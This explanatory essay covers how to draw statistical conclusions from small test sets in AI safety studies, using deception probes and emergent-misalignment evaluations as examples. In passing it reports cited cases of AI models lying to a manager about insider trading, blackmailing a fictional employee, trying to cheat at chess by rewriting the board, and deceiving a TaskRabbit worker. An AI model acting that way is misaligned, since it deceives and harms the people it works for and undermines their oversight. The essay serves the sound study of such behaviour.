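# Drawing conclusions from very small held-out sets in AI safety studies

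## What a held-out set is and what small ones are asked to prove

A held-out set is a collection of examples that researchers set aside while building a method and use only at the end to score it. They need one because a method's results on the examples used to build it are a poor guide to its results on new ones. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, also use held-out sets, but much smaller ones. Many popular machine-learning benchmarks have around 10,000 test examples, while a study of deception in a language model may have a few dozen dialogues. Whether a few dozen are enough depends largely on the claim they are meant to support.

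### Fitting, tuning and testing

Researchers fit and tune a classifier before testing it. In fitting, a computer adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a training set. In tuning, researchers choose whatever fitting leaves open, such as how complicated the classifier may be, by comparing candidates on further examples, called the validation set. They then test the classifier on the held-out set, or test set. A split is one way of dividing the available examples into these three sets, and an item is one example in the test set.

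Scores on training examples overstate how well a model will do on new ones. In *Generalization*, a set of lecture slides from Boston University, Gardos (2026) takes ten points from a sine curve, adds random noise and fits polynomials of rising order to them. A ninth-order polynomial has ten adjustable coefficients, one for each point, so it passes through all ten and its training error is zero. But it swings sharply between them and predicts new points badly. A cubic misses some of the training points but has the smallest error on new ones. The ninth-order polynomial has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted the noise along with the pattern.

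Even linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, can have this problem. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, and a line can separate any three points that don't lie in a row, however they are labeled. In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for *d* + 1 points, a standard result included in *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Language models represent each fragment of text as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear classifier working on those numbers can therefore sort 60 training examples perfectly even if the labels were assigned at random.

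Tuning can also spoil a test. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* describe a classic mistake in a plan to detect cancer in 200 people from 1,000 gene measurements. The plan uses all 200 people to pick the 20 most predictive genes, and only then sets some people aside for testing. Because those people helped determine which genes were picked, the score will look good even if no gene is related to cancer. Tuning on training data alone avoids this problem, and *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) counts any search over settings as part of the method under test if it uses only that data. A team that tries twenty finished classifiers on one test set and reports the best score is using test data to choose, so its score has an upward bias known as a selection effect.

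### Probes, directions and scored behaviour

Some safety studies examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, while others examine only what the model writes. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to detect a property. The most common form is the linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define as a logistic regression on the activations at a single layer and token. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. For example, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to tell spam emails from ordinary ones.

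A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and researchers usually get one by subtraction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used one language model to rate another's answers from 0 to 100 for altruism. The researchers then averaged the activations behind the altruistic answers and subtracted the average for the others. Researchers can measure how far a new answer's activations lie along such a direction, or add the vector to a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

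Behavioural scoring needs no access to activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told models to play characters such as an oracle or a jester, asked each character the same 240 questions, and had another language model judge whether each answer played the part fully, somewhat or not at all.

A probe gives each example a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags the example. The false-positive rate is the share of negative examples (honest answers, say) that the probe flags. Recall is the share of positive examples that it flags. AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers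 0.5 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the threshold at 0.45, the probe flags two of the three deceptive answers and one of the two honest ones, so its recall is about 67% and its false-positive rate is 50%.

The size of the test set directly limits these measures. Tyagi and Heimersheim report recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is sensible for a monitor that will mostly see innocent text. But a test set with 20 negative examples can only give false-positive rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on.

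### Why safety test sets are small

The behaviour being studied is often rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim expect future developers to have many examples of good behaviour and only a few of bad, either because safety training worked or because a model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. Only the second explanation is alarming, but developers can't tell from the shortage of examples alone which one is correct.

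Other test sets are small because few people can provide the labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers compared the proposals in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team then kept only the labels that the researchers felt strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs. Estimated agreement among humans was 77%, compared with 60% for the model Claude Fable 5.

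Some studies need scenarios that someone has to write. Research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend, relies on elaborate fictional scenarios in which a model works for a company and, for instance, comes across an employee's secret affair. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, describes many of these. A good scenario takes time to invent, and slightly rewording it does not create a new situation.

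Tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are also expensive to run. For one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a collection in which an agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a second one. They ran 700 episodes, each a chain of reasoning steps and tool calls, and had another model label each action. Researchers disagree about whether the sample size of such a study is 700 or 14.

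### Few examples to train on, few to test on

A shortage of training examples is a different problem from a shortage of test examples. In their spam experiment, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one to ten spam emails, alongside 1,750 ordinary ones, and scored the probes on a separate test set with equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. A probe trained on three spam emails may well be poor, but anyone with enough test emails can still measure its performance precisely. Hollinsworth and colleagues had nearly the opposite problem, with 163,016 transcripts in their training dataset but only 14 scenarios in the SHADE-Arena test.

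Eve and colleagues split the variance of a test score into evaluation noise, which comes from having a finite number of test items, and training instability, which arises because other training data would have produced a different classifier. Only evaluation noise matters for a claim about one finished probe. A claim about the method for training such probes must also account for training instability, which can't be estimated from a single trained probe.

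### How far off a score may be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population of questions. The test score is an estimate of the score on that whole population, which is what the researcher wants to know. The standard error measures how much the observed score would typically vary from one such draw to the next. For items marked right or wrong, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share right and *n* is the number of items.

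Miller gives the example of an invented model that scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.655 × 0.345/5,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The standard error is largest when half the answers are right, at 5 points for 100 items and 1 point for 2,500. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The usual formula is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives roughly 64% to 67% for the mathematics test. This formula assumes many items and can be inaccurate with a few dozen.

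Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with 80% power to detect a ten-point gap between two methods will miss a real gap of that size one time in five. Miller recommends calculating power beforehand to learn whether a test can answer the question.

### Five claims

The least demanding claim is that a behaviour can occur. One clear instance proves it, and more add little. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which a model managing a fictional stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and sometimes gave its manager a false account of the trade. The researchers who ran it used a single scenario, called their finding an existence proof, and declined to say how likely such behaviour was in practice. Such claims fail for reasons that have little to do with sample size. In a famous story, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker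 on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

To claim that a behaviour occurs at some rate, a study needs both a count and a population of situations that the count represents. The population is often missing. In a widely reported experiment, models blackmailed a fictional employee, but the scenario had closed off other ways of reaching the goal. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that results like these show that a model can produce the behaviour, but that we can learn relatively little from them about its propensity (its tendency to do so unprompted) or how common the behaviour would be in the real world. Very low rates are also hard to measure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study events with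 probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where random sampling is hopeless. A developer who finds a single failure by deliberate search can't infer from it which end of that range the failure belongs to.

Very often the claim is that one method beats another. On SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest rival that read only the agent's visible actions. The claim depends on the one-point difference, which has its own uncertainty. When both methods are tested on the same items, Miller advises a paired comparison, which takes the difference on each item and so removes much of the noise from some items being harder than others.

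A fourth claim is that a result carries over to new conditions, and adding more test items from the original conditions hardly helps to support it. When Tyagi and Heimersheim had ten or fewer spam emails, training with many ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of their best probes by 0.045 on average. On spam text messages, which the probes had not been trained on, the gain was only 0.012, and recall at the 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.031. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well their deception probes performed. Forty test items that share one set of instructions cannot reveal that variation.

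The hardest claim to support is that a behaviour is absent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) placed four leading models in the role of coding assistant at an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. How reassuring this null result is depends on how many chances to fail the models had and how realistic those chances were. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the hundreds or thousands of queries in a typical evaluation with the billions that deployed models handle each day. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 queries, a 1,000-query test will miss it about nine times in ten, but it will occur around 100 times in every million queries from the public.

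### A study with 40 items

The calculations that follow use a fictional study. A team has 120 dialogues in which a language model answers a user, and human readers have labelled each answer as deceptive or honest. The team fits a linear probe on 60 dialogues, uses another 20 to choose which layer of the model to read, and holds out the last 40, half deceptive and half honest. The baseline is a second language model that reads the text of each dialogue and classifies the answer as deceptive or honest.

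The probe and the baseline classify the same 40 items. The probe gets 34 right (85%) and the baseline gets 30 right (75%). The team wants to report that its probe detects deception and does so better than the baseline.

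## How published safety studies report results from dozens of examples

The team with the 40 dialogues measured an accuracy of 85% and a ten-point lead over the baseline. Real teams have reported numbers like these in quite different ways. Of the seven studies compared below, three score what models write and four look at activations. Several of them take their test questions from the same 2025 experiment.

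### Emergent misalignment and its eight questions

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) only on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers have since produced the same effect with many other models and kinds of training data, but most have kept the original way of measuring it, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions, and a second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. They then discard the incoherent answers and report the share of the rest that score below 30 for alignment.

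*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI models, found that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten. The standard set has eight questions and an extended version has 56.

Eight questions measure the overall size of the effect rather well. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 models. They tested each one on the eight questions, on the 56, and on a new benchmark of 3,202 items drawn from existing test collections, with about 400 items for each of eight kinds of misbehaviour. Across the 104 models, the correlation with the overall benchmark score was 0.84 for the rate on the eight questions and 0.90 for the rate on the 56.

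The eight questions were much worse at showing what had changed. The benchmark measures each kind of misbehaviour on a scale where 0 is no change from the original model and 1 is the worst possible rate. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. A researcher can learn a good deal from eight questions about which of two fine-tuned models is worse overall, but much less about whether a model has become deceptive.

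Domingues and colleagues also computed 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap. They redrew the test items at random 300 times, allowing repeats, recalculated the score each time, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. For one of Google's Gemma models, the interval ran from 0.213 to 0.225. That is very narrow, but it covers only evaluation noise. The team trained each of the 104 models once, with one seed, so nobody knows how much the score would change if they trained the same model on the same data again, and more test items wouldn't show it. They acknowledge the single seed and call the gaps between their intervals lower bounds on the total uncertainty.

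*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions from Betley and colleagues to classify checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned. With one answer to each question, 6% is 4.3 answers, so it takes five misaligned answers to label a checkpoint dangerous. The paper puts the noise floor for an unmodified model at about 1.4%, or one answer in 72. In a search over possible thresholds, 5% scored slightly higher than 6%, and at 5% four misaligned answers would have been enough.

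The same paper puts the start of noticeable misalignment at about 8%. If a checkpoint's true rate is 8% and its answers are independent, it will pass, by giving four or fewer misaligned answers, about 31% of the time. A checkpoint with a true rate of 4% will fail about 16% of the time. The real error rates are probably somewhat higher, because the test discards refusals and incoherent answers, leaving fewer than 72 to count.

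The judge adds uncertainty that an interval based on the number of questions does not include. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers repeatedly, changing the judge and the rule for scores that fall exactly on a threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Under the 6% rule, the same answers would pass with one judge and fail with another. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model from Meta on harmless statements of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were still scored as misaligned.

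Some teams sample many answers to a small number of questions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied models they had trained to follow a written constitution. To check for emergent misalignment, they sampled 25 answers to each of eight questions, or 200 answers per model. They saw no egregious misalignment before the later training stage that was their main subject. Their charts show 95% intervals for single models and, where they repeated the training, a dot for each run.

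### Features and probes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million latents, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning on bad advice. They added each one to the original model's activations and kept the ten that made it most misaligned. Adding one of the ten, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models.

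Wang and colleagues measured all this on 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues. Ten of the prompts concerned health, and only two were open-ended remarks, such as a user saying they felt bored. The team used the same 44 prompts to rank the latents, choose the final ten and measure what those ten did, so the reported effects on the original model include some selection effect, though it is hard to tell how much. The suppression result is less exposed to this problem because the team chose the ten latents by their effect on the original model and then tested them on fine-tuned ones, but the prompts were still the same. For the fine-tuning, they trained each model with three seeds and plotted all three results. They also read samples of the answers to confirm that models with high scores were misaligned.

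In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a deception probe trained in one setting works in others. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) They trained a linear probe on dialogues in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played a role and had an opportunity to lie, then tested it on three other datasets. All four datasets came from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on a dataset in which the model plays a trader who has hidden insider trading and now has to confirm that there was none. It was 0.706 on the trader's reports to a manager and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly at a task.

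GPT-4o had labelled every answer as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. Dropping the ambiguous ones removed a large part of the data and left 122, 255 and 621 answers in the three test sets. The AUROC of 0.874 comes from 84 deceptive answers and 38 honest ones. A standard approximation, which needs only the AUROC and the number of examples in each class, gives a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.93. The test set of trader's reports is twice as large, but its interval is wider, about 0.63 to 0.79. Only 61 of its 255 answers are deceptive, and an AUROC closer to 0.5 is also noisier. Yoo and Skapars show 95% intervals as error bars on their charts but give the scores without intervals in the text.

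Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained probes on as few as one spam email, repeated their main experiments with ten seeds that reshuffled the splits. Averaging over the seeds evens out some of the training instability. They also trained probes to detect dishonesty in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Using 340 honest examples, rather than matching the number of dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of their best probes by 0.055 on average. The test sets were balanced between the two classes, but the paper does not give their sizes, so a reader can't work out the evaluation noise.

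*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) applies linear probes to models with emergent misalignment. One probe is trained to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, and another to detect whether a model describes itself as misaligned. The paper evaluates both with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. It reports the average AUROC and the standard deviation across the five parts for harmful answers, but only the average for self-descriptions.

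| Study | Test items | Seeds, splits and models | Claim | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domingues and colleagues | 3,202 from existing benchmarks, beside the 8 and 56 standard questions | 104 fine-tuned models, one seed each | Models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways | 95% intervals, for test items only |
| *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* | 72 questions from Betley and colleagues | Threshold tuned across several seeds | A checkpoint is dangerous above 6% | A noise floor of about 1.4% |
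| Khursheed and colleagues | 8 questions, 25 answers to each | One base model, three constitutions | No egregious emergent misalignment after character training | 95% intervals for single models |
| Wang and colleagues | 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues, also used to choose the latents | Three seeds per fine-tuned model | A "toxic persona" latent controls emergent misalignment | Each seed plotted |
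| Yoo and Skapars | 122, 255 and 621 answers from existing datasets | One model, one training dataset | A few directions let a probe transfer to new settings | 95% intervals on charts |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Balanced sets of unstated size | Ten seeds; five for a series of Qwen models | Extra negative examples help when positive ones are scarce | Averages over seeds |
| *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* | At least five per class in each part | One division into five parts | Tests whether activations reveal harmful behaviour | Standard deviation across parts, for one of two probes |

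### How often papers report statistics

The best count of how often papers use statistics to compare results comes from outside safety research. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

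The 16% figure is approximate. When two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 across the whole questionnaire, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The figure also covers benchmarks in general, only 8.1% of which measured alignment. Benchmarks tend to be larger than the test sets in the table above, so researchers may have felt less need to report intervals for them. That would make 16% a poor guide to smaller studies, though it's not obvious whether it would be too high or too low.

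Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. This affects what a confidence interval would mean if the authors had reported one. In Miller's account, the standard error applies to questions drawn at random from a larger population. When someone has picked eight questions because they seemed likely to bring out bad behaviour, the formula still produces a number, but it is unclear which population that number describes.

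Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that passed or failed. They write that benchmarks typically give these proportions without confidence intervals, but they don't say how many benchmarks do this. Their example is AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, which reports an 89% refusal rate as a single figure.

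Authors are aware of the problem. Yu and colleagues found some acknowledgement of uncertainty in 94% of the benchmarks, usually in a disclaimer. Where authors did something practical about it, they mostly checked whether different graders agreed. Agreement between graders matters, as the range from 3.7% to 12.9% shows, but even perfect graders would not remove the uncertainty that comes from using only eight questions.

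Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found something similar in a very small pilot of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or the risks that remained, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie coded all ten alone and gives a 95% interval for each proportion. The interval for zero out of ten runs from 0% to 27.8%, which supports the modest conclusion that independent checks are not common. The pilot did not count how many papers reported intervals or tests.

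The available reviews of interpretability, the study of how models work inside, don't show how studies report results from dozens of examples. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. They examined ten papers, then had two people code another 30. None had a section stating these assumptions, but the coders of the 30 papers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) is more relevant. It studied methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular ability, and judged that researchers seldom report such findings with uncertainty estimates. This is an informed opinion about one branch of interpretability, and the paper gives no percentage.

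There seems to be no census of statistical reporting in safety or interpretability papers. The seven studies in the table are illustrations, and it would be wrong to conclude from their proportions that, say, four in seven safety papers report no interval.

### Recurring patterns

Studies that divide their data only once are easy to find. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* tests on each of five parts of its data in turn, but uses a single seed to assign examples to parts. It accepts parts with as few as five examples of each class. Such a part has only 25 positive-negative pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes the part's AUROC by 0.04. The standard deviation across the five parts measures how much their results differ, but not how much their average would change with a different division. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026),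 by contrast, runs each probe design with 100 seeds per dataset and reports both the median and the best result.

Studies also tend to give no uncertainty for the number that supports their claim, which is often a difference. Yoo and Skapars improved their probe by restricting it to 19 principal components, which are directions along which the training activations vary. This raised the AUROC on the trader's reports from 0.706 to 0.881. They used 0.929, the AUROC they had reached with labelled examples from the test dataset, as an upper limit, and concluded that their method closed 78% of the gap (0.175 divided by 0.223). All three AUROCs are estimates, but they gave no interval for the 78%. On sandbagging, the method closed 25% of the gap, a gain of 0.056.

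Readers can't work out the interval for the difference between two models by looking at each model's error bar. Domingues and colleagues treat two neighbouring models as tied if their intervals overlap, which is a cautious rule for declaring a winner but a poor test of whether the models differ. When both models have answered the same items, a paired comparison is more precise, and it can show a clear difference even if the intervals overlap.

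How authors select the numbers they compare can matter as much as the interval. Tyagi and Heimersheim's gain of 0.055 is an average over their five best probes by AUROC. In another experiment, they had a language model write extra spam emails to add to the real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples worked best for the five best probes, but tripling it worked best on average across all 13 probe designs. Neither result is wrong, but a reader who saw only one would think the question more settled than it is.

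The choice of baseline can have an even larger effect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares its new designs with two linear classifiers. The best new designs had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for a logistic regression from earlier work and 0.814 for a linear probe trained with the same software as the new designs. The gain is therefore about 0.03 or 0.16, depending on the baseline, and running 100 seeds doesn't settle which comparison is fair.

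Claims that a method generalizes often rest on one or two new datasets. Yoo and Skapars tested on three, but two of those use the same story about a trader. They call the results on one of these two, the trader's confirmations, uninformative because the original probe already did so well that nearly every method scored about the same. Their claim that the method improves transfer therefore rests on two datasets, with a large gain on one and a small gain on the other. Tyagi and Heimersheim had one new dataset for spam, the text messages, and reported their mixed result as inconclusive.

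A new dataset can reveal only the kinds of failure that its examples can trigger. Gupta and colleagues tested two of the probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on honest examples that resembled deception. Depending on the example, the model was being sarcastic, speaking as a medieval peasant who knew no better, or translating somebody else's lie. The probes often flagged these examples as deceptive. The stories about traders contain no sarcasm, so a probe could do very well on all those dialogues and still mistake sarcasm for deception.

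The last habit is counting repeated answers as separate items. Khursheed and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of eight questions, which show precisely how a model responds to those questions but give much less evidence of how it would respond to others. Suppose that 20 of a model's 200 answers are misaligned, a rate of 10%. If all 200 were independent, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 2 percentage points. But if all 20 came from one question, the misalignment rate would be 80% for that question and 0% for the other seven. The standard deviation of those eight rates is about 28 points, so the standard error is 28/√8, or about 10 points, almost five times as large.

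Sampling 1,000 answers to each question would shrink the first figure to about a third of a point but barely change the second. Researchers can avoid the mistake without collecting more data. Domingues and colleagues use a bootstrap that redraws whole items, and *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), another study of emergent misalignment, redraws whole families of similar questions in some of its analyses.

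## The view that striking results need no error bars

Several of the studies in the table gave no interval for the number behind their main claim. Some researchers don't think that matters much, because they believe the important discoveries in a young field are obvious once seen and error bars mostly help weak results look respectable. One version of this view comes from interpretability researchers at Anthropic, and another from a critic of how machine-learning conferences use statistics.

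### Structure as evidence

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn (2024) contrast mature sciences with new ones. Physicists who test general relativity against a rival theory know the competing hypotheses, so they can look for a measurement on which the two disagree, and a single number can help them choose. Interpretability researchers rarely know that much. Olah and Jermyn compare their position to that of a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain where the Sun gets its energy, who would never have thought of nuclear physics. A single number is little help in thinking of a new hypothesis.

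Summary statistics can also hide important differences between datasets. Anscombe's quartet consists of four sets of eleven points that share the same means, standard deviations and correlation, but on a graph one is a noisy trend and another is a smooth curve. Olah and Jermyn see a similar danger when researchers invent a metric for some property of a model and then measure it with great care, because error bars can't show whether the metric tracks the property. They made this mistake themselves when they judged a new way of training sparse autoencoders to be promising based on summary statistics, and they discovered the error only when they looked at the resulting features.

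They propose to rely instead on what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced it. Their main example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells under a microscope. They write that such results "hold up as notable even if they're cherry picked". Hooke may have left out hundreds of dull things he looked at, but he would still have discovered cells.

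This is a good argument for discoveries like cells, but it does not apply to a score of 34 out of 40. An accuracy has no detail in it and is a summary statistic, the kind of number that Olah and Jermyn distrust. The team with the 40 dialogues could still use the argument by showing how the probe's output changes from word to word. If the output rose at each false statement and fell afterwards, in one dialogue after another, readers would have some reason to believe in the probe, however wide the interval around 85%.

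### Recht's case against error bars

Authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, must complete a checklist. In *Standard error of what now?*, a post on his blog arg min, Ben Recht (2025) traces how its section on statistics grew. In 2021 the only question was whether authors had reported error bars, for instance across seeds, which Recht calls "not the worst question in the world". By 2024 there was a long paragraph on how to calculate and label error bars, but authors still did not have to release their code. Recht took this as support for his thesis that statistics is "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval".

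Recht had set out the thesis in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025). Regulators need to say in advance what evidence they will accept. In the United States, the usual standard for a new drug is two randomized trials with statistically significant results. Statistical tests suit this purpose because everyone can agree on the rule before anyone knows the outcome. Recht doubts that the tests have been nearly as useful for establishing which scientific theories are true, and he says that nobody has explained how such rules improve conference papers.

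Recht concludes that error bars matter less now that test sets have become so small, though people had told him that this makes them matter more. His example is AIME, a benchmark taken from a mathematics competition, which he counts as having 15 questions. He says, "If a machine can solve a single one of these problems, it's interesting!" Anyone who wants to know how a model did on 15 questions can read the 15 answers.

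This is useful advice for understanding the results on the 40 dialogues. The probe made six mistakes, and if the team printed them, a reader might notice that five involved polite white lies, which an interval would not show. But the reader could not learn from those six mistakes how often the probe would fail on other dialogues.

Recht (2025) adds a historical argument in *Metascience of pull requests*. He writes that researchers built machine learning largely without significance tests or confidence intervals, and that held-out test sets have worked well for reasons that statistical theory does not explain. He concludes that warnings about testing many hypotheses without correction are "wildly overstated". The record is impressive, but popular benchmarks tend to be large. At an accuracy of 85%, the usual 95% interval extends about 0.7 percentage points either side with 10,000 items and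 about 11 points with 40.

By the same figures, his claim that systematic errors (flaws in how a study measures something) matter more than sampling errors is very likely true with 10,000 items but could go either way with 40. Gupta and colleagues got a nine-point range from different judges and scoring rules, which is a large systematic effect but no larger than the sampling error of a 40-item test.

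### What one instance proves

Recht's remark about solving a single problem is sound, because one clear instance is enough to show that something can occur. An interval adds almost nothing to such a claim. If researchers run a single trial and the model misbehaves, the exact 95% interval for its rate of misbehaviour runs from 2.5% to 100%.

The hard part is verifying that a striking case is what it appears to be. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models played chess against a strong program and sometimes tried to cheat. OpenAI's o3 attempted to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, and we don't need an error bar to conclude that it can do so. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. An unexpected move may just be a bad one, so even fifty of them wouldn't prove that a model can cheat.

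Some researchers defend anecdotes as a reasonable way to look for worst cases. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but reply with the example of a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can distinguish the two. One bad call proves that the player can make bad calls, but it is not evidence of a tendency to cheat. Most people who read that a model schemes take it to mean that the model has a tendency to scheme.

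### What a perfect score leaves open

A claim about a rate needs more than one case, even when every case points the same way. Suppose that a probe classifies 10 of 10 test items correctly. If its true accuracy is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is *p*¹⁰. The exact 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower end is the value of *p* for which *p*¹⁰ = 0.025, or about 0.69. A probe that is wrong on three new items in ten could therefore have produced the perfect score, though it would do so only about 3% of the time.

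| Perfect score | Lower end of the exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% |
| 40 of 40 | 91% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% |
| 368 of 368 | 99% |

Researchers who care only about the lower end of the interval sometimes assign it the whole 5% error probability, which raises the lower bound for a perfect score to 74% with 10 items and 86% with 20. The usual formula of 1.96 standard errors doesn't work for a perfect score. With 10 items, the standard error is √(1 × 0/10), or zero, so the interval has no width even though the sample is small.

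Striking results can do without error bars when the difference is large enough, even with only ten items. If one method gets 10 of 10 right and another gets 0 of 10, the first is probably right at least 69% of the time and the second at most 31%, but readers can see which is better without those figures. Smaller differences do need error bars. Suppose the second method gets 7 of the same 10 items right. The methods then disagree on three items, and the first wins all three. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and one method or the other would win all three one time in four.

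### Hullman's reply and the problem of artefacts

Eight days after Recht's first post, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, asked in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) why some machine-learning researchers were so dismissive of statistics. She was mainly concerned with the step from results to conclusions. In the comments under her post, she wrote that she would have less of a problem with papers that said their method came out ahead in a couple of settings, but that they instead imply it should replace whatever came before. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) had already made a similar complaint about psychology and machine learning. Authors in both fields imply that their claims generalize, and leave so much of their procedure unstated that the claims are hard to refute.

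Hullman wants authors to say how uncertain their results are when they make general claims, but she doesn't think significance testing is the answer either. A commenter replied that overgeneralization is a systematic error, which error bars do not measure, and that printing error bars gives a false impression of rigour.

The commenter is right that an interval can't show whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans amazed crowds by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. As Summerfield and colleagues recount, his trainer unknowingly cued him by breathing out at the right moment. Suppose Hans had got 20 sums out of 20. The lower bound of 83% would have been a sound estimate of how often he stopped at the right number with his trainer beside him, but not of his ability to do arithmetic, and further sums would only have made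 the interval narrower.

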